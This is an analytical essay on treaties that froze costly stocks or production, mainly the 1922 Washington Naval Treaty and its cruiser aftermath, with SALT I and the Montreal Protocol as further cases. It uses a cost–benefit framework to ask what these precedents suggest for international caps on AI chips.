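# Past treaties that froze costly stocks or production, and what they suggest for limits on AI chips

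## What counts as a costly freeze, and how is its cost measured?

A costly freeze is an agreement in which states stop adding to a stock, or hold or cut production, at a real loss to at least some of those who must comply. Governments have made such agreements about warships, missiles and industrial chemicals. Some researchers and campaigners now want one for AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The older treaties are the closest thing we have to evidence on whether states would accept such a freeze, and at what cost.

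Most of the evidence comes from three agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the US government printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the battleships of five naval powers. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), from the SALT I talks, froze the missile launchers of the United States and the Soviet Union. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) froze and then all but ended production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in older refrigerators and spray cans.

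| Signed | Who | What it limited | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers; almost no new capital ships for ten years | To 31 December 1936 |
| 26 May 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines | Five years from 3 October 1972 |
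| 16 September 1987 | At first a few dozen states, now every UN member | Production and consumption of CFCs, later of many other gases | No end date |

These treaties did not all freeze the same kind of quantity, and a few terms keep the differences straight:

- A stock cap limits how much of something a state may hold at one time. The naval treaty set American capital ships at 525,000 tons.
- A production freeze holds yearly output at the level of a chosen past period. CFC makers first had to stay at roughly their 1986 output.
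- A phase-down is a timetable of cuts that follows a freeze. For CFCs in richer countries it ran to a quarter of the 1986 level from 1994 and zero from 1996.
- A baseline is the past quantity from which a freeze or cut is measured, in this case output in 1986.
- A grace period gives some states extra years before the limit binds them. Developing countries that used little CFC got ten.

A production freeze can let the stock of a durable good keep growing for a while, whereas a stock cap limits the total directly. For example, a country that makes 100 machines a year, each lasting six years, can fully comply with a production freeze while its stock grows to 600. This difference matters less for a gas that leaks away.

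Governments can also inflate their baselines. A government that knows its limit will be based on output in a future year has a reason to produce more that year. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 5*, the protocol's clause on developing countries, sets the baseline for CFCs at the average of 1995 to 1997, which was still in the future when the protocol began. But the clause also caps that baseline at 0.3 kilograms per head, which reduces the incentive to raise output.

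### Four kinds of cost

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on appraising regulations, EPA (2024), defines social cost as the sum of all opportunity costs, meaning everything that people give up because of a rule. Very little of this has to appear in a government's budget. The losses from a freeze fall into four categories.

A state that has to scrap an asset loses the service the asset could still have provided, less its upkeep. Transport Scotland's *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016) gives the standard rule, which is to leave out money that a decision can no longer recover. Suppose a battleship would be worth 25 million when finished, with 30 million already spent and 10 million still to pay. Scrapping it half-built costs the state 15 million, the finished worth minus the remaining bill, less any salvage value. A minister who has to explain the lost 30 million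 to parliament may feel differently, which can make a treaty harder to sell but doesn't make it cost more. The naval negotiators allowed for salvage in 1922 by letting each power turn two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers "in order to effect economy".

Benefits forgone are what owners would have gained from the ships, launchers or chemicals that were not made because of the freeze. When a freeze covers something people use every day, most of the argument is usually about these benefits.

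Firms also have to retool factories, and some workers lose their jobs. Estimates of the cost of a lost job vary widely. *Public Policy-Induced Changes in Employment* discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Masur and Posner to value each lost job at more than five times the worker's previous pay, or over $250,000 for someone who earned $50,000. At $250,000 each, ten thousand lost jobs would cost $2.5 billion. The paper treats such high figures as claims that need careful analysis, and the cost is far lower when a worker quickly finds a similar job. Any estimate of total adjustment costs should therefore include a wide margin of error.

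The last cost is the expected loss if others cheat, which is the chance that a rival breaks the limit times the damage if it does. This loss grows as limits get stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, model two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but beyond a cut of about 37 percent, even permanent retaliation fails to deter cheating. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the temptation to cheat rises faster than the gains from the deal, which should worry anyone who designs a deep freeze.

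### Compared with what?

All four costs need a point of comparison, and the right one is the world without the treaty. Counterfactual cost is what a state lost compared with what it would have done anyway. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, builds ten more each year, and signs a five-year freeze at 100. Measured against the day of signing, it has given up nothing. Measured against its own trend, it has given up fifty launchers. Downs and colleagues suggest both yardsticks and call both crude. (Economists call the world without the policy a "baseline" too, as EPA does. A treaty baseline is only a figure from the past.)

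The trend can mislead, because a country may already be about to stop building. In *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American officials wrote that they had "no plans or prospects for increasing the numbers of land-based launchers". If so, the freeze on those launchers cost the United States almost nothing, and any cost fell on the Soviet Union. The officials conceded that the Soviets might not have planned to build more either. They were arguing for the agreement, so they had reason to make its cost look small. Still, the example shows how a limit can be formally binding and cost almost nothing, which Downs and colleagues suspect is the normal case.

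### Rivalry value and civil value

How much a state loses from a freeze also depends on why it wanted what was frozen. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, the economist Robert Frank (2005) asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house among neighbours who have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house among neighbours who have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most would choose four weeks of holiday while others get six over two weeks while others get one. Frank calls goods like houses positional because people judge them largely by comparison with what others have, and goods like holidays nonpositional because people judge them largely by the amount they get themselves. He finds the same pattern in military arms races, where both sides spend more on weapons and less on ordinary consumption, but neither ends up safer.

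For treaties, the matching terms are rivalry value and civil value. Rivalry value is the value of having more of a thing than a rival has, and it shrinks if both hold less. Civil value is a thing's value to its users regardless of how much rivals hold. Nearly all of a battleship's value is rivalry value. If two equal navies each go from thirty battleships to twenty, the balance between them hardly changes and both governments save money. A refrigerator has civil value because it keeps food cold however many the neighbours own. A cap on the gas inside it leaves its users worse off even if every country complies, unless another gas can replace it.

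So a mutual cap on weapons can pay for itself. *The Future of Arms Control*, an early essay in the field, starts from the premise that military preparation is not a zero-sum game and that enemies can both gain by cutting its costs and risks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) goes further and treats arming as the same kind of puzzle as war, because two states could in principle negotiate the outcome their arms would have produced and avoid the cost of arming. Worldwide, that cost was about 2.2 percent of output in 2016.

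The saving is less clear-cut in practice. A state that expected to win the race gives up its lead, which is a real loss to it even if the two states together come out ahead. A third power outside the treaty still has its ships. A limit can also sacrifice civilian value. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least a little civil utility. Battleships were a simple case because they were easy to tell apart from cargo vessels, so negotiators could cap warships and leave merchant shipping alone.

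### An acceptance test

These pieces fit into one sum. A state gains from a freeze, and so has reason to accept it, if

race spending avoided + threat reduced + side payments > (benefits forgone − value of substitutes) + adjustment costs + expected loss from cheating.

"Threat reduced" means the fall in expected harm from war, accidents or the product itself. A side payment is money, technology, a promise about territory or another benefit that a state receives for accepting a limit; the state that provides it subtracts it. A substitute is another product or method that provides most of the same service without the feature the treaty limits, and its value is counted after subtracting its extra cost. To avoid double counting, the lost service of scrapped assets goes under benefits forgone and the cost of dismantling them goes under adjustment.

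This sum can help identify which cost or benefit a government's refusal to accept a freeze depends on. Cabinets do not decide by calculating it, and nobody can reliably put a monetary value on a slightly lower chance of war.

In this example, two invented states both use a certain machine in their factories and armies. State A is richer and has spent more on the race. State B would save less from a freeze, but its industry depends on the machine just as much. The figures are in billions of dollars over ten years.

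| | A | B | B with a substitute | A paying B | B paid by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race spending avoided | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Threat reduced | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Side payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −11 | 11 |
| Benefits forgone, net of substitutes | −30 | −30 | −15 | −30 | −30 |
| Adjustment costs | −8 | −5 | −5 | −8 | −5 |
| Expected loss from cheating | −10 | −5 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Balance | 12 | −10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

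Without help, A accepts the treaty and B refuses. If engineers find a substitute that restores half of what B's factories would lose, B's balance rises from −10 to 5 and it signs. Alternatively, A can pay B any sum above 10 and below 12, which leaves both better off than no treaty. A payment of 11 gives each a gain of 1.

A payment only moves gains from A to B. If B had been 15 short, A could not have covered the shortfall without losing on the deal, because A had only 12 to give. A substitute increases the total gain, and if A's factories can use it too, it also improves A's balance.

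A deal with such a small margin can also fail if one estimate changes. Suppose A's entry of 10 for cheating is a 10 percent chance that B secretly breaks the limit, multiplied by damage of 100 if it does. If A's intelligence service raises its estimate of that chance to 25 percent, the entry becomes 25, A's balance falls from 12 to −3, and A rejects the deal before anyone discusses payments.

Coe and Vaynman work out the cheating problem formally. In their model, a deal that relies on spying alone, with no inspections, can hold only if

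δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

On the left, S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming or conflict. The bracket is the chance that a cheater loses its reward, either because its secret programme succeeds and becomes obvious (probability λ) or because it has not yet succeeded and the other side's spies catch it (probability τ). On the right is the gain from cheating, which is the difference between W, the value of conflict to a newly armed state, and V, what that state would get after the deal collapsed, weighted by the chance of success, minus k, the cost of arming. The symbol δ discounts the future. The larger the surplus, the less reliable the spying has to be for the deal to hold. Inspections would make detection more likely, but they may also show an enemy where to aim, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to that trade-off.

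*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses a different scheme. It judges whether a limit is desirable by weighing a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. It judges whether a limit is feasible by the clarity of the rules, the ability to comply and to verify, and the number of states that must agree. This works well for something like the ban on blinding lasers, but less well for a freeze on a commercial product, because it leaves out a manufacturer's lost sales and money paid to a reluctant government. It does include the number of states needed, which adding up costs one state at a time can easily miss.

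### AI chips

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors that run AI models by doing many simple multiplications at once. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, and the computing capacity they supply is called compute. A chip cap would limit the number or total computing capacity of the AI chips a state may hold. Its proponents fear what much more capable AI systems could do, and that states will race to build them first. They focus on chips because anyone can copy software, while advanced chips are expensive physical objects from a small number of factories, which a government might hope to count. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list restrictions on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify an agreement on military AI. They also liken AI to electricity because it has so many civilian uses, so a cap would take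 away civil value as well as rivalry value. The rivalry value may also be unusually slow to level off. *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts from AI Safety Fundamentals, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose strategic value levels off once a state can be sure of striking back, whereas AI's has no obvious plateau.

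## What did the naval powers give up in 1922, and why did they agree?

Battleships had almost no civil value, so the naval treaty is a nearly pure test of whether states will give up military strength against their rivals to save money. In 1921 the United States had fifteen new capital ships under construction, and Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had stopped building capital ships when the First World War ended, but it now planned four very large new ones to avoid falling behind.

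On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the American, British and Japanese navies stop building capital ships at once. He also named the ships each should scrap. Within three months the three powers, joined by France and Italy, had signed a treaty whose terms on capital ships were quite close to his proposal.

### The terms

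The treaty named the capital ships each navy could keep in 1922 and set the total tonnage each fleet would reach as new ships replaced old ones. The lists and totals come from the British printing of the text, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924).

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
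| Capital ships kept in 1922 | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tonnage of those ships | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 221,170 | 182,800 |
| Long-run total, capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Total, aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

(The tonnages of the ships that France and Italy kept are in metric tons, which are slightly smaller.)

The treaty limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and set long-run totals equal to fifteen ships of that size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. No gun could exceed 16 inches in calibre. A new carrier could normally displace up to 27,000 tons, and any other warship up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The treaty set no total for those other warships, and the navies competed in cruisers instead.

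The building holiday ran for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, until November 1931. During it, nobody could begin a capital ship, apart from two that Britain could start immediately and a few that France and Italy could start from 1927. After that, a navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion, and could begin work on the replacement when the old ship was seventeen. Tables in the treaty scheduled the replacements year by year. The American table starts with two new ships in 1931 and ends with a fleet of fifteen in 1942, six years after the treaty's earliest expiry date. It extends that far because the treaty would continue until one of the powers gave two years' notice.

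Within six months, the owner of a ship marked for scrapping had to remove its guns, its ammunition and either its side armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. No power could sell or give a warship to a foreign navy, or build one above the treaty's size limits for a country outside the treaty. Each also had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a new capital ship or carrier and how large the ship would be. The treaty provided for no inspectors, perhaps because a 35,000-ton ship takes years to build and is very hard to hide.

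### Why they counted tons

Hughes took tonnage as his unit of measurement from his naval advisers. In the speech, which the Senate printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, he said that the tonnage of capital ships could fairly measure the relative strength of whole navies, because a navy's smaller ships should be in reasonable proportion to its large ones. Tonnage also allowed credit for unfinished work, and by one contemporary account of the American method, a half-built ship counted for half its size. A limit on the number of ships would have encouraged every navy to build bigger ones.

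But the three navies weighed their ships differently. In December, Hughes explained that 35,000 tons by the British method was about 37,000 by the American one, according to Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference*. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Because fuel did not count, a navy with long distances to cover could carry more oil without giving up guns or armour.

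Tonnage was still a crude measure of strength. When Japan asked to swap an old battleship for a new one, Hughes said the ships differed little in tonnage but considerably in fighting value. The lists of named ships let the negotiators correct for this. For example, the lists left Britain with the largest tonnage, which Hughes's side thought fair because many of the British ships were older.

Naval aircraft were the one weapon the Americans did not try to limit, on the grounds that navies could readily adapt them from commercial types. Their proposal set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the treaty included none of them.

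### Which ships went

Published counts of the scrapped ships differ, mostly because sources count unbuilt ships and later replacements differently. Hughes's opening offer and the treaty's lists compare as follows.

| | Hughes's offer, November 1921 | Treaty lists, February 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 unfinished, 15 old | 13 unfinished, 15 old, then 2 more old ships |
| British Empire | 19 old, plus 4 planned | 20 old, plus 4 planned, then 4 more old ships |
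| Japan | 7 new, 10 old, plus 8 planned | 6 unfinished, 10 old, plus 8 planned |

The offer came to 66 ships (30 American, 19 British and 17 Japanese). That count leaves out four planned British ships, although their 172,000 tons are included in the offer's total of about 1.88 million tons. Hughes was inconsistent about planned ships, because his count of seven new Japanese ships includes two that Japan had gathered material for but not yet begun. By mid-December his total had risen to 68 ships, mainly because Britain had agreed to give up four more old ones.

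The treaty's lists give 70 ships to be scrapped, including the six old ones that the United States and Britain would keep until their last new ships were ready. That figure excludes the twelve planned ships, as well as six others (two per power) that their owners could disarm and keep for non-combatant uses.

According to Hansard (1926), the record of parliamentary debates, the First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that Britain had scrapped twenty capital ships under the treaty, which matches the twenty names on the treaty's list. Britain had also turned one more ship into an accommodation vessel and scrapped another that it could have kept for that purpose. These two fit the *Colossus* and the *Collingwood*, which the treaty let Britain keep disarmed. The First Lord also confirmed that Britain had dropped the four planned ships. His answer appears to leave out the four old ships that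 were due to go when the two new ones were finished.

Many of these ships were near the end of their service. The first fifteen American battleships given up were between 13 and 20 years old, and two had already reached the age at which the treaty allowed ships to be replaced. None of the scrapped British ships was in full commission at the time of the conference. The unfinished ships were a much greater loss, and all of them belonged to the United States and Japan.

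### What the treaty cost and saved

Hughes said that the United States had already spent over $330 million on its fifteen unfinished ships. That money could not be recovered whatever the conference decided, so it is not part of the treaty's cost. Some of it also went into ships the United States kept, since it finished two of the fifteen as battleships and converted another two into aircraft carriers.

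The most widely quotable figure for American savings is $5 billion over fifteen years. Rogers, in *U. S. to Save Five Billions*, a wire-service report from February 1922, attributes it to American naval experts and lists what went into it:

| Item | Assumption | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of 30 scrapped ships | $3 million a ship each year | $1,350 million |
| New ships not built | Two a year at $40 million each | $1,200 million |
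| Finishing 13 ships | $520 million in all, less $330 million spent | $190 million |
| Shore bases | $10 million a year | $150 million |

These items add up to about $2.9 billion, or $3.2 billion if each new battleship cost $50 million, the price the experts expected for future ones. Only compound interest, at roughly 6 or 7 percent a year, would bring the total to $5 billion.

The assumptions also make the estimate too high. The largest item applies the upkeep of a modern battleship to old ships that the navy would have retired during those fifteen years anyway. The second assumes that Congress would have paid for two new battleships every year. It also leaves out the ten replacements that the treaty's table allowed the United States to begin between 1931 and 1936, which would have cost about $400 million at the same price. One mistake makes the estimate too low. The $330 million covered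 fifteen ships, including two that were already far advanced and that the navy kept, so finishing the other thirteen would probably have cost nearer $250 million than $190 million.

A more cautious estimate would assume that Congress finished the thirteen ships and then stopped. At the experts' own prices, completing them, maintaining them for fifteen years and running the extra bases would have cost a little under $1 billion. Congress might also have abandoned some of the thirteen, which would make the saving smaller still. The treaty very likely saved the United States money on any of these assumptions, but $5 billion is far too high an estimate.

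Other estimates from the time were lower. The Federal Reserve Board put the saving on the current building programme at about $200 million, according to Associated Press' *U. S. Will Save by Naval Cuts*, and expected Britain and Japan to save roughly as much each. It expected no immediate saving for France and Italy, because neither had planned to expand its navy. In March 1922 a House subcommittee predicted that naval spending would fall by at least $175 million in the next fiscal year, but most of that cut would have come anyway. The subcommittee traced only a small part of it directly to the conference, according to Evening Star's *America's Navy* (1922).

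Britain's accounts allow a better comparison with what would have happened without a treaty, because the Admiralty had already drafted a budget for that case. Hansard (1922) records its spokesman describing the budget to the Commons in March 1922. Gross naval estimates had already fallen from £96.5 million in 1920–21 to about £91.25 million in 1921–22. For 1922–23 the Admiralty had drafted net estimates of £81.2 million, including £11.75 million, about a seventh, for the first full year of work on new capital ships. The spokesman said that without the Washington treaty he would have presented those estimates, or very nearly those.

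The four planned ships would have cost about £30 million, and the First Lord said in 1926 that Britain had saved all but £2 million of it. The treaty allowed Britain to build two battleships, which would have cost around £12 million at the same price per ton, so the net saving on construction was roughly £16 million. The First Lord also estimated that keeping each of the four ships in full commission would have cost £500,000 a year. Scrapping old ships saved much less, about £100,000 a year for each one in reserve. More savings would have come later, because the Admiralty expected to follow the first four ships with others.

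Not everyone agreed that Britain would have spent so much without a treaty. A committee on national expenditure under Sir Eric Geddes argued that the navy could cut another £21 million from the draft even if the conference changed nothing. A third of that would come from removing 35,000 officers and men whom the committee considered surplus. The Admiralty's spokesman replied that the surplus was a statistical delusion and that the committee had confused the navy's peacetime distribution of men with its plans for war. He had a motive to defend his department's budget, but such a large dispute over what Britain would have spent without a treaty makes any exact figure for the treaty's savings somewhat doubtful.

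### Who bore the cost

The treaty saved taxpayers money, but it also meant lost orders for industry. Within days of Hughes's speech, commentators in London pointed out that twelve large British firms, with £48 million of authorised capital between them, depended on naval work, and that many of their employees would have to look for jobs in other industries. The Admiralty was also cutting its own dockyards, including the one at Gibraltar, although it said it could have made some of those cuts without the treaty.

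The treaty did not promise compensation to shipbuilders, armour makers or their workers, so each government had to settle with its own contractors. In the United States, senior naval officers told the Associated Press that builders' claims for cancelled ships might offset a considerable part of the $200 million saving. The £2 million that Britain failed to save on its four ships presumably went partly to such claims and to work already done.

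These payments moved money from taxpayers to builders, so they were a cost to the treasury but not to the country as a whole. The country did lose the time that yards and workers spent idle or moving to other work. The treaty's exceptions reduced this loss a little by letting British yards build two new battleships, letting American yards finish two, and letting yards convert some of the other hulls into carriers.

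Naval officers lost influence as well as ships. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, diplomats ran the conference and used the admirals only as technical advisers, and most admirals left believing their governments had compromised national safety. In Japan, the resentment split the navy into factions for and against the treaty.

### Why the governments agreed

On paper the United States gave up the most. In March 1921 the Admiralty forecast how many capital ships in each navy would incorporate the lessons of the war if current building continued (Hansard, 1921). The treaty's tables include a similar count of ships designed after the battle of Jutland in 1916.

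| Modern capital ships in 1925 | Forecast without a treaty | Treaty schedule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 3 |
| Japan | 11 | 2 |
| Britain | 1 | 3 |

The two counts may define a modern ship slightly differently, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. If the race had continued, the United States would have had by far the strongest modern fleet in the world, but it gave up that lead and accepted equality with Britain.

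The United States may never have had the lead to trade. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes how American voters had turned against military spending in the 1920 elections and the postwar boom had collapsed into a deep recession. Senator William Borah tried to stop battleship construction by cutting the navy's funding, and introduced a resolution directing the president to call an arms conference. President Warren Harding resisted, then accepted a modified version after both houses had passed it. He still meant to use the American programme as a threat, and told Hughes that if polite talk failed, they would declare an arms race.

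Congress and the Budget Bureau were unenthusiastic about naval spending even after the treaty had capped it. *Time* reported that the Bureau cut $70 million from what the navy's General Board wanted, and that the assistant secretary of the navy protested that the United States would fall below its permitted ratio. Andrade (1966) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, that naval strategists adjusted to the treaty limits far more easily than to neglect by Congress. If he is right, the United States gave up much less than the fifteen modern ships in the table suggest, because Congress might not have finished the fleet anyway. In return, Hughes got rival powers to stop building too.

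The offer was better than Britain's government had hoped for. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* reports that the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, feared Britain would have to join a new naval race if the conference failed. The Admiralty had thought a successful conference might limit later American and Japanese programmes, but it had still expected to have to build its own first four ships, and even its first eight. Britain's official standard was a navy as strong as any other single power's, and the treaty let it meet that standard with a largely old fleet and only two new ships.

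Japan had a weaker economy than either rival and had to import much of its raw material. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, also saw a military advantage. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he reasoned that Japan could shrink the American fleet that threatened it by accepting a limit on its own. The forecast for 1925 supports his reasoning, since the treaty would leave Japan with nine fewer modern ships than it had planned and the United States with fifteen fewer.

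France and Italy had war damage to repair and no large building programmes to abandon. France still disliked its place in the ranking. When it ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship.

### The bargains behind the ratio

Japan was slow to accept a limit of 60 percent of the American total. Its strategists doubted that a fleet of that size could defeat the United States in the western Pacific, and part of the navy wanted 70 percent. During the talks, American code-breakers in an office called the "black chamber" were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, so Hughes knew how far Tokyo would compromise, and the Japanese delegates didn't know he knew. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, this gave the Americans an advantage, but the cables confirmed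 what Tokyo newspapers were already reporting about Japan's terms. The code-breaking probably made Hughes more confident about holding out for 60 percent, but it's harder to argue that he would have failed without it.

Japan agreed on the condition, set by Katō, that the powers leave their Pacific fortifications as they were. The final treaty froze fortifications across much of the western Pacific. The United States could not strengthen Guam, the Philippines or the Aleutians, although Hawaii and the Panama Canal Zone were exempt. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong and for its islands east of 110 degrees longitude, which left it free to build at Singapore. Japan accepted it for Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles and several other island groups. Harding stopped work on Guam and in the Philippines as soon as the powers signed.

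Under the acceptance test, this concession was a side payment in security instead of money. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific without bases there would arrive short of fuel and repairs, so a Japanese fleet with 60 percent of its tonnage would be relatively stronger in home waters than elsewhere. Some retired American officers thought the concession absurd. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reproduces one naval critic's argument that the quarrel over the ratio was "merely a cloud of dust" to conceal Japan's real objective. The critics had a point about the defence of the Philippines, but the United States gave up less than it appeared to if Congress was as unwilling to pay for distant fortresses as for ships.

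In return, the Americans wanted an end to the alliance between Britain and Japan, which dated from before the war. Officials in Washington worried about having to face both navies together. Under the Four-Power Treaty of December 1921, Britain, Japan, France and the United States agreed to respect one another's islands in the Pacific, to hold a joint conference over disputes there, and to consult if an outside power threatened them, but not to fight for one another. The treaty's last article ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance as soon as all four had ratified. Ending the alliance removed one reason for the United States to want a navy larger than Britain's, and the treaty gave Japan a place in a wider agreement to replace the ally it had lost.

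The smallest bargain concerned one new Japanese battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in service. Japan kept it and gave up the older *Settsu*. Because that left Japan with two of the latest ships, the United States completed two more of its own and agreed to scrap the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*. Britain had only the *Hood*, which predated some of the war's lessons, so it gained the right to build two new battleships in return for scrapping four old ones. Keeping one ship with strong support in Japan had therefore led to four more new battleships, and Hughes gave up part of the saving to keep the ratio he wanted. The long-run tonnage totals rose by 5 percent, from 500,000 to 525,000 for the two largest navies and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan.

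The right to convert two condemned hulls into carriers also made the losses easier to accept. The converted ships could displace up to 33,000 tons each, as long as a power stayed within its carrier total. The American battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service as carriers in 1927, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. In 1922 the navies had used nearly all of their battleship allowances and almost none of their carrier allowances. Somogyi and Blanton think this did much to encourage carrier building. At the time, the conversions looked mainly like a way to recover some of the money already spent on the hulls, but the carrier turned out to be a substitute for the battleship and eventually a better weapon.

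## Why did the naval limits lapse in 1936?

The naval limits ended on 31 December 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Japan left mainly because opponents of the limits had won control of its navy, and because its conquests in China had turned the United States into a likely enemy. Displacement, the shift of effort from what a treaty limits to what it leaves free, used up some of the savings but did not end the treaty. The powers spent much of the 1920s competing in the kinds of ship that the treaty left free, and in 1930 three of them limited most of those ships as well.

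### The race in cruisers

A cruiser is a fast warship, smaller than a battleship, that scouts for the fleet and protects or raids merchant shipping. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for cruisers. Britain wanted about 70 to patrol its empire. France refused any total for smaller ships unless it received a bigger battleship quota, and Thomas Buckley, in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), thinks this saved the British from having to object themselves. The negotiators took the size limit from an existing British class, the *Hawkins*, and navies soon treated it as the standard size for a new cruiser because anyone who built smaller ships risked being outgunned.

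Shortly before the next conference, in 1927, Time counted fourteen of these "treaty cruisers" for Britain, four for Japan, three for France, and two each for Italy and the United States. Both American ships were still under construction. Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in 1927, finished or unfinished, and the United States had 155,000, according to Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy. Congress had authorised eight large cruisers but paid for only two. Britain started building nearly twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history.

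During the battleship holiday, naval competition moved to cruisers and submarines, but John Maurer, in the same volume as Buckley, is probably right that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, goes too far in calling the holiday "a fiction" because of this shift. At *Time*'s price of about $10 million each, all 25 treaty cruisers would have cost roughly as much as six battleships at the price American experts assumed in 1922, and the United States alone was building fifteen capital ships when the Washington conference opened. This estimate leaves out smaller cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so the full cost of the shift was higher.

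The limits did cap total carrier tonnage, and Japan used nearly all of its share. By 1936 it had three carriers totalling 79,000 tons, against a limit of 81,000. The United States also had three, but it was more than 50,000 tons below its limit. Hoffman thinks the battleship holiday pushed all three large navies to spend more on carriers than they wanted. For example, the American navy's General Board ranked carriers last in its budget requests and battleship modernisation first.

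Submarines had no limit until 1930. Britain tried to ban them in 1922, but France refused. France and Japan then built submarines and large cruisers to make up for their smaller battleship quotas, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*.

### Failure at Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the powers to Geneva in June 1927 to extend the battleship ratios to smaller ships. France and Italy stayed away, and Britain and the United States soon disagreed about cruisers. Britain wanted many fairly small ones, while the United States wanted equal total tonnage and, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927) reported, refused to give up 10,000-ton cruisers or let Britain have a larger cruiser force than its own. The Spectator (1927), in London, blamed the Americans for not moving "one inch" from their formula.

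Ratios suited battleships because a battleship's main job was to fight other battleships. Britain needed some of its cruisers to cover its long trade routes, and it would still have needed those if the Americans had built fewer.

Politics also hurt the talks. Neither Coolidge nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, put much personal effort into them, and an American admiral had threatened the Japanese beforehand with a race backed by America's "unlimited wealth". The conference broke up on 4 August, but its failure did not set off an all-out race. Coolidge asked for more cruisers, while Britain announced that it would build only one of the three it had planned for the following year, as Time reported. Britain's decision gave some support to Winston Churchill, then in charge of the country's finances, who argued that economic circumstances limited navies more than treaties did.

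### The London treaty, 1930

When the powers met in London in January 1930, the American stock market had crashed and governments wanted to cut spending. President Herbert Hoover and the new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, both wanted a deal. The resulting *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (available on the naval history site NavWeaps) divided cruisers into heavy ones, with guns above 6.1 inches, and light ones. It allowed the United States more heavy cruisers than Britain, and Britain more light ones.

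| Limit at end of 1936, in tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

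The three powers also agreed to start no replacement battleships before 1937. This postponed the ten American replacements in the 1922 schedule, which were worth about $400 million. The powers withdrew nine old battleships from service (five British, three American and one Japanese). That left Britain and the United States with fifteen each and Japan with nine, the numbers the Washington treaty had planned for the 1940s.

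France and Italy could not settle their rivalry and did not accept the new tonnage limits in the 1930 London Naval Treaty. The treaty therefore included an escape clause for the three powers that did accept them, Britain, the United States and Japan. If naval building by any other country threatened one of the three, it could exceed its limits after explaining why, and the other two could then expand in proportion.

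Japan's navy had demanded 70 percent of the American heavy cruiser force and 78,000 tons of submarines, the amount its building programme was due to reach. It got 60 percent of the cruiser force and a third less submarine tonnage than it wanted. To make this easier to accept, the United States promised not to finish its last three heavy cruisers before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Until then, Japan would have about 72 percent of the American tonnage.

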